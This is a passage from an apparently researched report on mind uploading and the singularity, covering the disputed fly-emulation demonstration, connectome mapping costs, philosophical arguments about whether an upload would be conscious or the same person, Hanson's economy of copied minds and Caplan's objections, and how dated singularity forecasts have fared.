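Neuroscientists quickly objected. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to adjust a network that translated between the two. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked like a fly although its "brain" came from a worm (*The digital sphinx*). Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that the brain model is right.

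In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network connected to the same body might also walk. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said the obvious control is to replace the real wiring with random connections and see whether the behaviour remains. Eon's account describes no such test. The objection is decisive for walking, because the trained controllers produce it. It is weaker for grooming and feeding, because experiments on real flies had already identified the neurons that trigger them. But the 2024 model had reproduced those circuits without a body, so the video added little evidence about the brain. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

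A real fly upload would have to pass harder tests. One, raised in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is whether Eon's model shows known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that tracks a fly's heading by moving around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. This is a good test because it checks the brain's internal workings, which a trained controller cannot imitate. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, calls in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* for researchers to agree on definitions and success criteria before anyone claims an upload again.

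### The price of a map

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, after adjusting for inflation. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

The price of $100 per neuron is only a crude guide for larger brains, because zebrafish neurons are tiny. A larva packs about 100,000 of them into 0.08 cubic millimetres, which comes to $125 million per cubic millimetre. Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses, so far fewer fit in the same volume, and microscopes have to image all of that tissue. At the zebrafish price per cubic millimetre, a human brain would cost about $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A mouse brain would cost $7 billion if priced by neuron and about $56 billion if priced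 by volume.

Mapping could also become much cheaper. Proofreading has accounted for more than 95% of the cost of mapping mouse brains with electron microscopes, so software that made it unnecessary would cut the cost about twentyfold. Expansion microscopy may save more, because it swells the tissue with a water-absorbing gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, which are much cheaper. It can also show which proteins each synapse contains, which modellers need to know and electron microscopy mostly can't show. No team has used it to map a whole mammalian brain at this resolution.

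Even the $100 figure is partly a forecast, because proofreading of the zebrafish maps was still under way. Neither total includes the cost of working out how the neurons behave, which can't yet be done at any price.

### Digital twins

Some projects model a brain's activity instead of its structure, which avoids the cost of mapping a connectome. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University announced one such project, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, in November. Researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans, collected from roughly 100 people over five years.

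The scans will come from two methods that work from outside the skull. Functional MRI tracks the flow of oxygen-rich blood, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active. Each measurement averages over a very large number of cells. Magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of many neurons acting together, is much faster but less precise about location. Neither method can detect the pulses of a single neuron or show which neurons connect.

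A digital twin of this kind learns to predict how a brain will respond. Wang and colleagues (2025) built one for the visual cortex of mice by training a network on recordings of about 67,000 neurons in eight animals as they watched films. It could predict how the neurons would respond to new films. Such a model lets researchers try thousands of images on a computer and test only the most interesting ones on an animal. A human version might help doctors study disease or choose treatments.

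Neither model is an emulation, because a network can predict activity accurately without containing the connections that cause it. The Stanford model would also learn very little about any one person, because its volunteers will spend an average of 140 hours each in the scanners, which is less than six days. If someone asked the twin about a childhood holiday that never came up during those hours, its answer would be a guess, like that of the model trained on the diary.

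## Whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be you

Suppose a computer ran a working emulation of your brain. The upload would remember your childhood holidays, make your jokes and insist that it felt fine. We still wouldn't know whether it felt anything, or whether it was you. It might be conscious but a different person from you, as an identical twin would be.

Philosophers usually explain consciousness by saying, as Thomas Nagel did, that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. It feels like something to have a headache or see a red shirt, and presumably like nothing to be a stone. No instrument detects this feeling directly, even in other people, so the debate relies more on arguments than on experiments.

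### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists think consciousness depends on a system's functional organisation, the pattern in which its parts affect one another and turn inputs into outputs. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons produce it either.

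His main argument comes from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers assumes that a silicon copy of a brain would feel nothing, then looks for absurd consequences:

1. Take a person watching a basketball game, and a silicon copy with the same functional organisation that experiences nothing.
2. Replace the person's neurons with chips, one by one. Each chip responds to every input exactly as its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.
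3. Experience is present at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish in one step or fade over many.
4. If it vanishes in one step, replacing a single neuron switches off a whole field of vivid experience. No known law of nature contains such a jump.
5. If it fades, somebody halfway through sees tepid pink where the players' shirts are bright red. He still judges that he sees bright red, because his brain works just as before. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences.
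6. Neither result is believable, so the silicon copy probably has experiences after all.

The copy might still have different experiences from the original. Chalmers's second argument is directed against this possibility:

1. Assume that the silicon copy sees blue where the person sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that the experience must change noticeably between at least two neighbouring stages.
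3. Take someone at the earlier of those two stages. Install the next batch of chips in his head as a backup circuit, with a switch between it and the neurons it copies.
4. Flip the switch back and forth. The colours dance before his eyes, but he notices nothing, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of his brain.
5. Someone paying full attention could hardly miss such a change, so the copy's experiences are probably the same as the original's.

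Chalmers presents these as plausibility arguments, not proofs. The dancing argument might not rule out a slight difference in experienced colour, since ten unnoticeable steps might add up to a small change. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Many critics deny that a chip could ever respond exactly as a neuron does. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth concludes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle". He gives several reasons in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, so a chip might need a metabolism to fire at the same moments. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons,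 passes straight through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems with the same functional organisation. If silicon cannot reproduce that organisation, the principle may still be true, but it does not apply to silicon. This reply defends the principle, but it gives people considering uploading no reason to believe that the machine would be conscious.

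Seth's examples, however, count more against replacing neurons with chips than against uploading. A chip among living neurons has to exchange real chemicals with them. In a complete emulation, the neighbouring neurons are simulated too, so the program can calculate how waste builds up or nitric oxide spreads and make each model neuron fire accordingly. The result would not have to be exact, since living brains are noisy. The examples suggest that an upload needs a good deal of chemical detail, but not that it is impossible. Chalmers could then restate his argument by replacing whole brain regions instead of single neurons, so that only the borders between regions would need real chemistry.

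### Being wrong about one's own experience

Other critics grant that the chips could work perfectly, but ask why a person could not be badly wrong about his own experience. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind because of brain damage, yet insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while the half-replaced person reasons as well as ever. According to Mogensen, Ned Block objects that this assumes what Chalmers needs to prove. If experience depends on living neurons, somebody who reports colours he no longer sees has a defect, even if his functional organisation is normal.

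For his own solution, Mogensen compares replacing neurons with chips to replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, at some stage it will be unclear whether the mixture of neurons and chips is still a brain. It is then indeterminate whether the person has the original vivid experience, but he never has a faded one, so he never mistakes a faded experience for a vivid one.

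This is a real gap in Chalmers's argument, but exploiting it requires accepting two further claims. One is that consciousness has borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that someone is conscious. The other is that a person cannot lose one part of experience while keeping the rest. If surgeons replaced only the neurons that handle vision, the person could not simply go blind while continuing to hear, because he would then be mistaken about his sight. Chalmers's argument therefore makes it harder to defend the view that a perfect silicon copy would not be conscious, but does not make that view unreasonable.

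### Storms, circuits and living cells

John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, thought that simulating a brain on a computer would no more produce a mind than simulating a storm makes anything wet. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, he also imagined how it might feel to have your brain gradually replaced by chips. As the chips spread, your field of vision shrinks. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice calmly say that you see a red object.

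Chalmers has good replies to both points. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated computer does compute, and Searle's comparison does not show whether consciousness is more like wetness or computation. The trapped patient's unspoken horror would have to occur somewhere in his head, but his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle does not believe that the chips can feel horror.

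Common sense favours Searle more in Block's thought experiment, where the population of China exchanges messages to reproduce the organisation of one brain. Few people believe that the nation as a whole would get a headache. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes this as an appeal to common-sense intuitions about collective minds. Chalmers distrusts such intuitions because, if we did not know that a hundred billion cells could have a headache, that would seem just as incredible.

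Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, offers a more exact reason to doubt that uploads would be conscious. It identifies consciousness with the power of a physical system's parts to affect one another as a single whole. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much of that power the system would lose if divided at its weakest point. A row of unconnected lamps has a Φ of zero because dividing it changes nothing. A network whose cells influence one another in loops can have a high Φ.

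In this theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring, not on the program it runs. A processor has the same wiring whether it runs a spreadsheet or a brain emulation, and its transistors mostly affect a few neighbours at a time. In 2024 Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a simple computer that simulated a network of four units. By their calculation, the network was one integrated whole, but the computer broke up into small pieces with very little Φ. An upload on an ordinary computer would therefore talk like you but have nothing like your experience. A silicon machine with a physical component for each neuron, connected as in the brain, might be conscious. Replacing neurons with chips inside the skull could then preserve experience, while transferring the same work to a data centre would end it.

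Many researchers reject some of the theory's consequences. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, regular network of simple logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that some such networks would be conscious. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, so the theory's conclusion about uploads is an extrapolation from tiny systems.

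Seth connects consciousness with life. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, but evolution had no reason to do this, and he doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is. Brains also depend on time, because living cells have to work constantly to avoid decay, whereas an algorithm gives the same answer whether a step takes a microsecond or a million years. The brain keeps the body alive by predicting and regulating things such as heartbeat and temperature, and Seth suggests that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive are how this regulation feels from the inside. On this view, simulating a body would not be enough for consciousness, because nothing in the computer would be staying alive.

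Seth does not claim to have proved this, and he allows that an artificial system might be conscious if it were sufficiently lifelike. Everything we know to be conscious is alive, but it also has neurons, a body and an evolutionary history, and any of these might be what makes it conscious. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things, in which case a machine could have them too. Patients who depend on machines to pump and clean their blood remain conscious, so consciousness does not require the brain to regulate every organ itself. Seth can reply that these patients' neurons are still alive.

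Asking an upload whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because a good emulation would say yes whichever of these theories is true. Chalmers still expects most people to accept that uploads are conscious once they have friends with partly replaced brains who behave as they always did. He is probably right about what people will believe, but Searle and Tononi would expect the same behaviour from a machine that felt nothing.

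### Four ways to copy a person

Even if uploads are conscious, an upload could be a new person who merely resembles you. If a machine built a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you and somebody then shot you, you would be dead even though the duplicate was unharmed.

According to psychological theories of identity, a person continues as long as each stage of their memories, intentions and character causes the next. According to bodily theories, a person continues only if their brain or living body survives. Branching theories allow one person to continue as several people. The table applies these theories to four cases, assuming psychological theories allow a person only one successor.

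| Case | Psychological theory | Bodily theory | Branching theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys the brain | You survive as the upload | You die | You survive as the upload |
| The scan leaves the original alive | You are the original if it is the closer successor; otherwise neither is you | You are the original | You continue as both |
| Chips gradually replace the neurons | You survive | You die somewhere along the way | You survive |
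| The scan destroys the brain and two uploads start at once | Neither upload is you | You die | You continue as both |

Chalmers imagines a scanner that uploads a man called Dave without harming him. Most people would say that the man who leaves the clinic is Dave and the upload is a copy. But the upload would be exactly the same if the scanner had destroyed Dave's brain, so it is hard to see why destroying the brain should turn the copy into Dave. One answer is that a person survives as their closest successor, which is the upload only if the original is gone. Dave's survival would then depend on what happens to somebody else, which many philosophers find unacceptable.

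Gradual replacement leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. He seems to survive each replacement, and if the person after each one is the same as the person before it, the person at the end is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the replacements kills him, even if each replaces only a single neuron. If he would also survive the same process over hours, minutes or seconds, it is hard to see why he would not survive having his whole brain replaced at once, which is much like a destructive scan.

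Perhaps the intermediate stages preserve identity. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace every plank over the years, but a replica built from scratch is a different ship. If somebody keeps the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them, however, there are two candidates for the original. The same could happen if surgeons kept Dave's neurons and reassembled them, so gradual replacement also runs into the problem of copying. Chalmers still considers it the safest way to upload and is fairly confident that it preserves the person. He leans towards thinking that destructive uploading does too, but would hesitate to try it.

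Two uploads from the same destructive scan have equal claims to be Dave. They cannot both be him, because they would then be the same person, and they soon have different thoughts. If a person survives only when there is a single successor, Dave has died, even though he would have survived if one of the computers had failed to start.

Branching theories avoid this result by changing what kind of thing a person is. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a mind is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case one person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading preserves identity "of a certain sort", namely the type of person rather than the individual example. Burning one copy of a book does not destroy the book. But each copy of a person, unlike a copy of a book, has a point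 of view and would object to being destroyed.

Philosophers disagree about these cases. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological theory of personal identity and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate out of new matter, 38% thought the traveller would survive and 31% thought the traveller would die. In a 2020 survey, just over half answered that uploading itself would be death, and about a quarter answered that it would be survival.

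### Parfit's divided brain

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that this dispute is about the wrong question. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of your brain into a new body, so that two people wake up with your memories. If only one half survived the operation, you would survive with it. It can hardly be worse for you if both survive, yet they cannot both be you. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity with someone in the future, rather than identity, and that you can have this continuity with two people at once.

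On this view, making a second upload does not harm Dave, and a destructive scan may be about as good as ordinary survival. The hardest case for Parfit is one in which the scanner copies you but damages your heart, leaving you a few days to live. Parfit thought this, too, was about as good as ordinary survival. Most people would still be afraid, and the copy would never remember those last days. Parfit could answer that the fear is natural but mistaken, since people developed it in a world without copies. He would still have to explain how two successors should share one house and one marriage, a difficulty Chalmers raises.

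### Searle's wager

Healthy people may have good reason to refuse uploading even if they think it would probably work. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, calls this argument "Searle's wager", after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. If Kurzweil is right that computers can think, those who refuse to upload miss some large improvements but still have a good life. If Searle is right, those who upload kill themselves and leave behind a machine that feels nothing.

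The strength of the wager depends on the numbers. Let p be the chance that uploading kills you, U the value of life as an upload, and B the value of the biological life you would otherwise have. If death is worth zero, uploading is the better bet when

(1 − p) × U > B, or U / B > 1 / (1 − p)

Agar thinks that even a 20% chance that Searle is right makes uploading irrational. But at 20%, uploading is rational if life as an upload is worth more than 1.25 times as much as the alternative, a condition that is easy to meet if Kurzweil is right about what uploads could do. The wager therefore depends on Agar's reasons for thinking that life as an upload would not be worth much more than the alternative.

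He gives two reasons. The first is that medicine will probably extend healthy life enormously before anyone can upload, so people will have a great deal to lose. The second is that vast intelligence may be worth less to us than its size suggests. He compares it with money. Most people would prefer a 1 in 10 chance of $1 million to a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. He adds that becoming far more intelligent might even stop parents from caring about their children. The comparison with money is a good answer to promises of millionfold intelligence. The medical forecast is much less secure, and if it is wrong, an upload's freedom from ageing could easily be worth more than the extra 25%.

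Agar's 20% covers only the risk that uploads are not conscious. If you are 80% sure that an upload would be conscious and 60% sure that a conscious upload would be you, your chance of survival is 48%. Life as an upload would then have to be worth about 2.1 times as much as the alternative to justify the risk.

Neil Levy replies in *Searle's wager* that a rule against anything that might cause death cannot guide action, because it would forbid far too much, including driving to work. This is a good objection to refusing to upload at any risk above zero, but not to refusing at a high risk, since nobody would drive to work at a 20% risk of death. Agar accepts that a tiny probability of death might not be enough reason to refuse.

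A trial run would not reduce the risk much. Agar imagines surgeons replacing only the part of your brain that does arithmetic. You would still become aware of the answer to 5 × 5, but you could not tell whether the implant had thought about it or merely delivered the result.

For someone with only a month to live, uploading is worthwhile even at a 90% risk of death if life as an upload is worth more than ten such months. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill, but expects few candidates to be so ill. With foreseeable methods, however, all candidates would have died before the scan. If the upload failed, they would lose only money and any chance that future doctors could revive the brain itself.

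The wager leaves out one outcome that could be worse than death. A faulty emulation might be conscious and in distress, or its owner might mistreat it, and it might be unable to end its own existence. The value of life as an upload would then be negative, so even a dying person would have something to lose by uploading.

### What the buyer of an upload's labour needs to know

A company that buys an upload's labour can ignore most of these doubts. An emulation with the functional organisation of a good accountant will prepare the same accounts whether or not it is conscious, and whether or not it is the person who was scanned. Searle and Tononi both allow for machines that behave like people without feeling anything, so their theories give the buyer no reason to pay less. Seth's doubts about replacing neurons do matter commercially, because an upload may work badly if a computer cannot reproduce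 what neurons do. The buyer could find that out by testing the upload.

Buyers might still care about these questions for moral or legal reasons. If the upload is a digital mind (a computer system capable of subjective experience), deleting it or making it work without rest could be a serious wrong, and governments might forbid both. Identity would affect who receives the wages and whether a surgeon's upload may use the surgeon's licence. Courts could settle those points by convention, as they do when companies split, without deciding whether the upload is the same person as the original.

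For the person being scanned, both questions are matters of life and death. Even if doubts about them deterred almost everyone, the supply of uploads might barely shrink, because an employer needs only one willing person and can copy that person's upload.

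## An economy of copied human minds

When an employer can copy one willing worker, the supply of labour no longer depends on how many people are born and trained. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that uploads would take over most jobs, and that wages would collapse while the world as a whole grew much richer. He expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which an "em" is an emulated mind. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, notes that Hanson's book gives less than a one in a thousand chance of a completely accurate forecast.

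The scenario leads to full automation without anyone having to understand intelligence. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing a mind from scratch was one of the hardest problems people would ever face. He compared uploading to moving old software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the software works, provided they understand the language it is written in. Uploading requires good models of small parts, such as synapses and cells, but no theory of how those parts produce thought. If uploading came before human-level AI, human labour would still be valuable when copying it first became possible.

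### What a copied accountant earns

Suppose a firm scans an accountant who earns $80,000 a year, and running the upload costs $10,000 a year for hardware, power and a simple virtual home. A copy is already trained, so it can start work at once and earn the firm a profit of $70,000 a year. Other firms see the profit and make copies too. As the number of accountants grows, their wage falls, and copying remains profitable until the wage reaches $10,000.

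If the running cost then halves to $5,000, copying becomes profitable again and the wage falls to $5,000. Customers who spend the same total on accountancy now employ twice as many copies. The copies are no poorer, because everything they need also costs half as much. A biological accountant has to compete at the same wage, but food and rent have not become cheaper.

Hanson also considered whether the copies would agree to this. An upload deciding whether to allow a copy would ask if the copy's life would be worth living at the expected wage, perhaps while paying off a loan for its hardware. Many would refuse, but if one accountant insists on $15,000 and another accepts $10,000, copies of the second will fill the market. A few willing people are enough to bring wages down, as long as they compete. If only one person's copies had a certain skill, they could limit their numbers and charge more,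 as software companies do. Hanson expected some groups of copies to do this to recover the cost of long training.

With wages low, the most numerous copies would come from capable people who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would look for such people because they are the most likely to repay. Hanson also expected copies to fear death less. If a copy ran out of money and somebody shut it down, the others might compare this to losing the memory of a drunken party. He expected copies to keep any leisure that made them more productive, so they would not become as poor as possible.

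### Fast minds and monthly doubling

Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if cheap hardware let the first uploads run so fast that they gained long experience before rivals arrived. Thousands of identical contract lawyers could share one reputation, but copies doing creative work would be short of new ideas.

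A mind runs faster on a faster computer, and a smaller body can move more quickly to match. Hanson calculated that a mind running 260 times faster than a human's would suit a body about 260 times shorter, or 7 millimetres tall. He estimated that each would use 16 watts and that billions could live in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. A billion would need 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large nuclear reactors. Hanson's talk *The Age of Em* describes uploads that run up to a thousand times faster than people, in a society whose classes differ by speed.

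The book assumes that the economy doubles every month, which would make it grow 4,096-fold in a year. Hanson's growth model, with cautious values, gave a doubling time of 18 months. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, quotes the two main arguments for the monthly figure in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. The first concerns a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The second is that economic growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and that a third jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month.

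Caplan calls the forecast the book's "single craziest claim". He expects planning rules, scarce resources and slow human workers to hold growth back, and would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps in growth, and that a country could come to dominate the world by removing the obstacles.

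Hanson's reply shows that a large jump is possible, but two past jumps are only weak evidence of the size of a third, as he admits in the book. The printer argument holds only if somebody supplies refined materials, power and floor space, which Caplan expects to run short. Monthly doubling also could not last, since it would multiply output about 17 million times in two years. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's, each month would feel like 83 years, so monthly doubling would feel like growth of less than 1% a year.

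### Humans as investors

Biological people could not live on such wages, so Hanson expects them to live on investments. If $10,000 in a fund grew as fast as the economy, it would be worth about $41 million after a year of monthly doubling. Someone who had invested nothing would lose their wage and have nothing to replace it. Hanson therefore advised people in 1994 to save more and to hold shares and property instead of relying on their ability to work. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes him as saying that only the typical copy would live near subsistence, while one that limited its copying might turn a small sum into "fabulous wealth".

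This depends on uploads continuing to respect human property. Hanson compares biological people to pensioners, whom workers do not rob, partly because doing so would threaten the laws that protect everyone's savings. Caplan objects that uploads would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40% per calendar year. This assumes about a hundred generations a year, each deciding independently, but the general point is sound. An arrangement that lasts for centuries as uploads experience time might last only months for humans. Hanson replies that he offered humans "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

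### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew much of his inspiration from Hanson's book but doubts the real world would look much like it. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he puts more weight on what uploads could do with their own lives. Someone unsure whether to take up meditation could have a copy practise for several years at high speed, then decide based on the results. Researchers could compare copies that differed only in the city they lived in or the school they attended, which would make social science far more exact. A temporary copy could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money.

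Uploads could also be safer than people. They would never have to be ill or hungry, and the designers of a virtual world could make it impossible for one person to hit another. But whoever controls the computer controls everything its inhabitants experience. Karnofsky warns that a ruler could program the world to reset whenever someone else was about to take power. He thinks a future with digital people could be very good or very bad, depending on the rules in place at the start.

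*Digital People FAQ*, a companion piece on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a good set of rules for uploads. Uploads would have full legal rights, and nobody could change their surroundings without their consent. Each would start with a prepaid contract to keep it running until at least 100 years after the birth of the person scanned. An upload could copy itself only if it could provide the same security for the copy. The owner of the computer would have to shut down any upload that asked to stop existing.

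The prepaid contract would make copying much less attractive. At $10,000 a year, a copy of a 40-year-old accountant would need $600,000 for the next 60 years, ignoring interest and falling costs. If the copy worked for all 60 years, a wage of $10,000 a year would cover this, but if better software made its skills obsolete after ten years, it would have to earn $60,000 a year during those ten. The rule would discourage firms from making copies for short jobs and then discarding them. It would also give an advantage to any country without such a rule. Karnofsky admits that his example leans towards optimism.

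### Refusal, slavery and law

Caplan thinks uploads would have no such rights. He expects most people, and therefore the law, to regard them as machines. In a post for Econlib (2016), he argues that employers would choose docile people to scan, make a few dozen copies, and use life-or-death incentives to find out how well the copies could perform. Employers could then threaten all later copies with terrible pain if they did any worse.

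Hanson replies that threats of pain mainly work for routine physical labour. He argues that firms would want to copy people like the few hundred most productive workers alive today, and that nobody thinks torture would make those people better at their jobs in the long run. Caplan counters that Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution and still built a bomb. Hanson reviewed research on slavery and found no reason to expect that all uploads would be slaves, as described in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*.

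In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argues that because the first scans will destroy the brain, volunteers will come forward only if they expect their uploads to be treated decently. This gives the first volunteers some bargaining power, but they could be mistaken about how others would treat their copies years later. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early uploads might come from people frozen after death, who could not negotiate. He also warned that a thief who stole one copy could make millions more and force them to work in secret.

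Selection makes refusal less likely but creates another problem for the forecast. Hanson uses research on ordinary people to predict how uploads will behave. Caplan argues that most of those predictions would be wrong if firms copied only humble workaholics. Hanson answers that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged 80% of the content wrong, but Hanson counted only 63% based on the specific errors Caplan had listed.

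Governments could also restrict copying directly. Hanson expected bans to fail unless nearly every country joined in, and thought a delay would make matters worse. Computers would keep improving, so the first uploads would be cheaper and faster, leaving less room for anyone else. He preferred a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to people who lost their wages. He noted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

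A ban would be easier to enforce if uploads needed enormous computers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an analysis from 2026, estimates that one upload would take up about 20,000 advanced AI chips, mainly because of the memory needed to store its synapses. It uses a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million such chips by the end of 2026, enough to run only 2,000 uploads. A workforce of uploads would therefore be hard to hide, though better hardware or a simpler model of the brain would make it easier.

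### If AI comes first

The most serious problem for Hanson's scenario is that AI has advanced much faster than uploading. He used to ask experienced AI researchers how far their field had moved towards human ability in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10% of the way, and at that rate the whole way would take two to four centuries. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) called slow progress in AI one of the most important assumptions in Hanson's book, and reported the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had preferred his informal survey to more rigorous ones.

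Ten years later, AI agents can complete many paid freelance projects, but nobody has emulated even a worm. Uploads would also struggle to compete on price. Running one on 20,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost $40,000 an hour. At one to five times human speed, it would do an hour of human work for $8,000 to $40,000, while a senior professional charges about $200. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

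Running the upload all year would cost about $350 million, though this estimate is rough and depends on how much detail a brain model needs. To reach the $10,000 assumed for the accountant, the cost would have to halve about 15 times, which would take 30 years if it halved every two years. But cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper, and AI developers can leave out everything in the brain that accountancy does not require. Uploads would then get only the jobs where a customer wanted a particular person.

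The wage argument still works if AI comes before uploading, and Hanson noted in 1994 that his advice to save and invest would suit that case too. His predictions about families of copies and their habits would not apply, because they require the workers to have human minds. Much of his reason for hoping that humans would keep their property would not apply either, because it relied partly on the uploads' social ties to humans.

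Hanson still presents the scenario, as in *The Age of EM* (2026), a talk he gave in Puerto Rico for the Foresight Institute, a technology research organisation. But he no longer ties rapid growth to uploads alone. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which he expects the economy to double every few months or faster after a transition sometime in the next few centuries. He thinks AI will probably drive this growth, either as brain emulations or in "more alien forms". In his book *The Age of Em*, he asked readers to think of uploads as their descendants. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he describes AI the same way and argues that AI replacing humans may be a natural part of civilisation's evolution.

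## How the dated predictions have fared

Hanson's most serious mistake was predicting that human-level AI was at least a century away. Other singularity forecasters have more often expected developments too soon. The table lists prominent dated forecasts for each of the four outcomes and for the singularity itself.

| Outcome | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing, 1950 | Judges are wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Came true over 20 years late |
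| Conversation | Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Open; machines have passed easier versions |
| Enhanced intelligence | Kurzweil, 2024 | Nanobots connect brains to the cloud | 2030s | Open; no such device exists |
| Automated labour | Moravec, 1988 | Hardware is fast enough for human-level machines | 2010 | About right |
| Automated labour | Kurzweil, 1999 | Cars drive themselves | 2009 | Missed; they now work in some cities |
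| Automated labour | Moravec, 1999 | Robots match human intellect | 2040 | Open |
| Copied minds | Sandberg, 2014 | Someone emulates a human brain, if it is feasible | 2064 (median) | Open; nobody has emulated any animal's brain |
| Singularity | Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Singularity | Kurzweil, 2005 | Machine intelligence vastly exceeds human intelligence | 2045 | Open |

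Vinge's window closes in 2030, four years from now. He stood by that limit, barring a catastrophe, in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The date looks far more plausible now than it did then. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, but adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Vinge had in mind a superhuman intelligence that would no longer need people to do either.

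Moravec was right about hardware, but robots could not yet make use of it. He estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in computer speeds to 2010. In the same special report, the science writer John Horgan put the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second. A Japanese supercomputer passed that speed in 2011, but no robot of that time came close to human ability.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is also based on a hardware forecast. As AI Impacts reconstructs the argument, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, it would then add 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, about the capacity of all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much, and a year's spending would buy a billion times more. AI Impacts asks why a profound transformation would not happen until computing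 capacity had exceeded that of all human brains by such a large factor.

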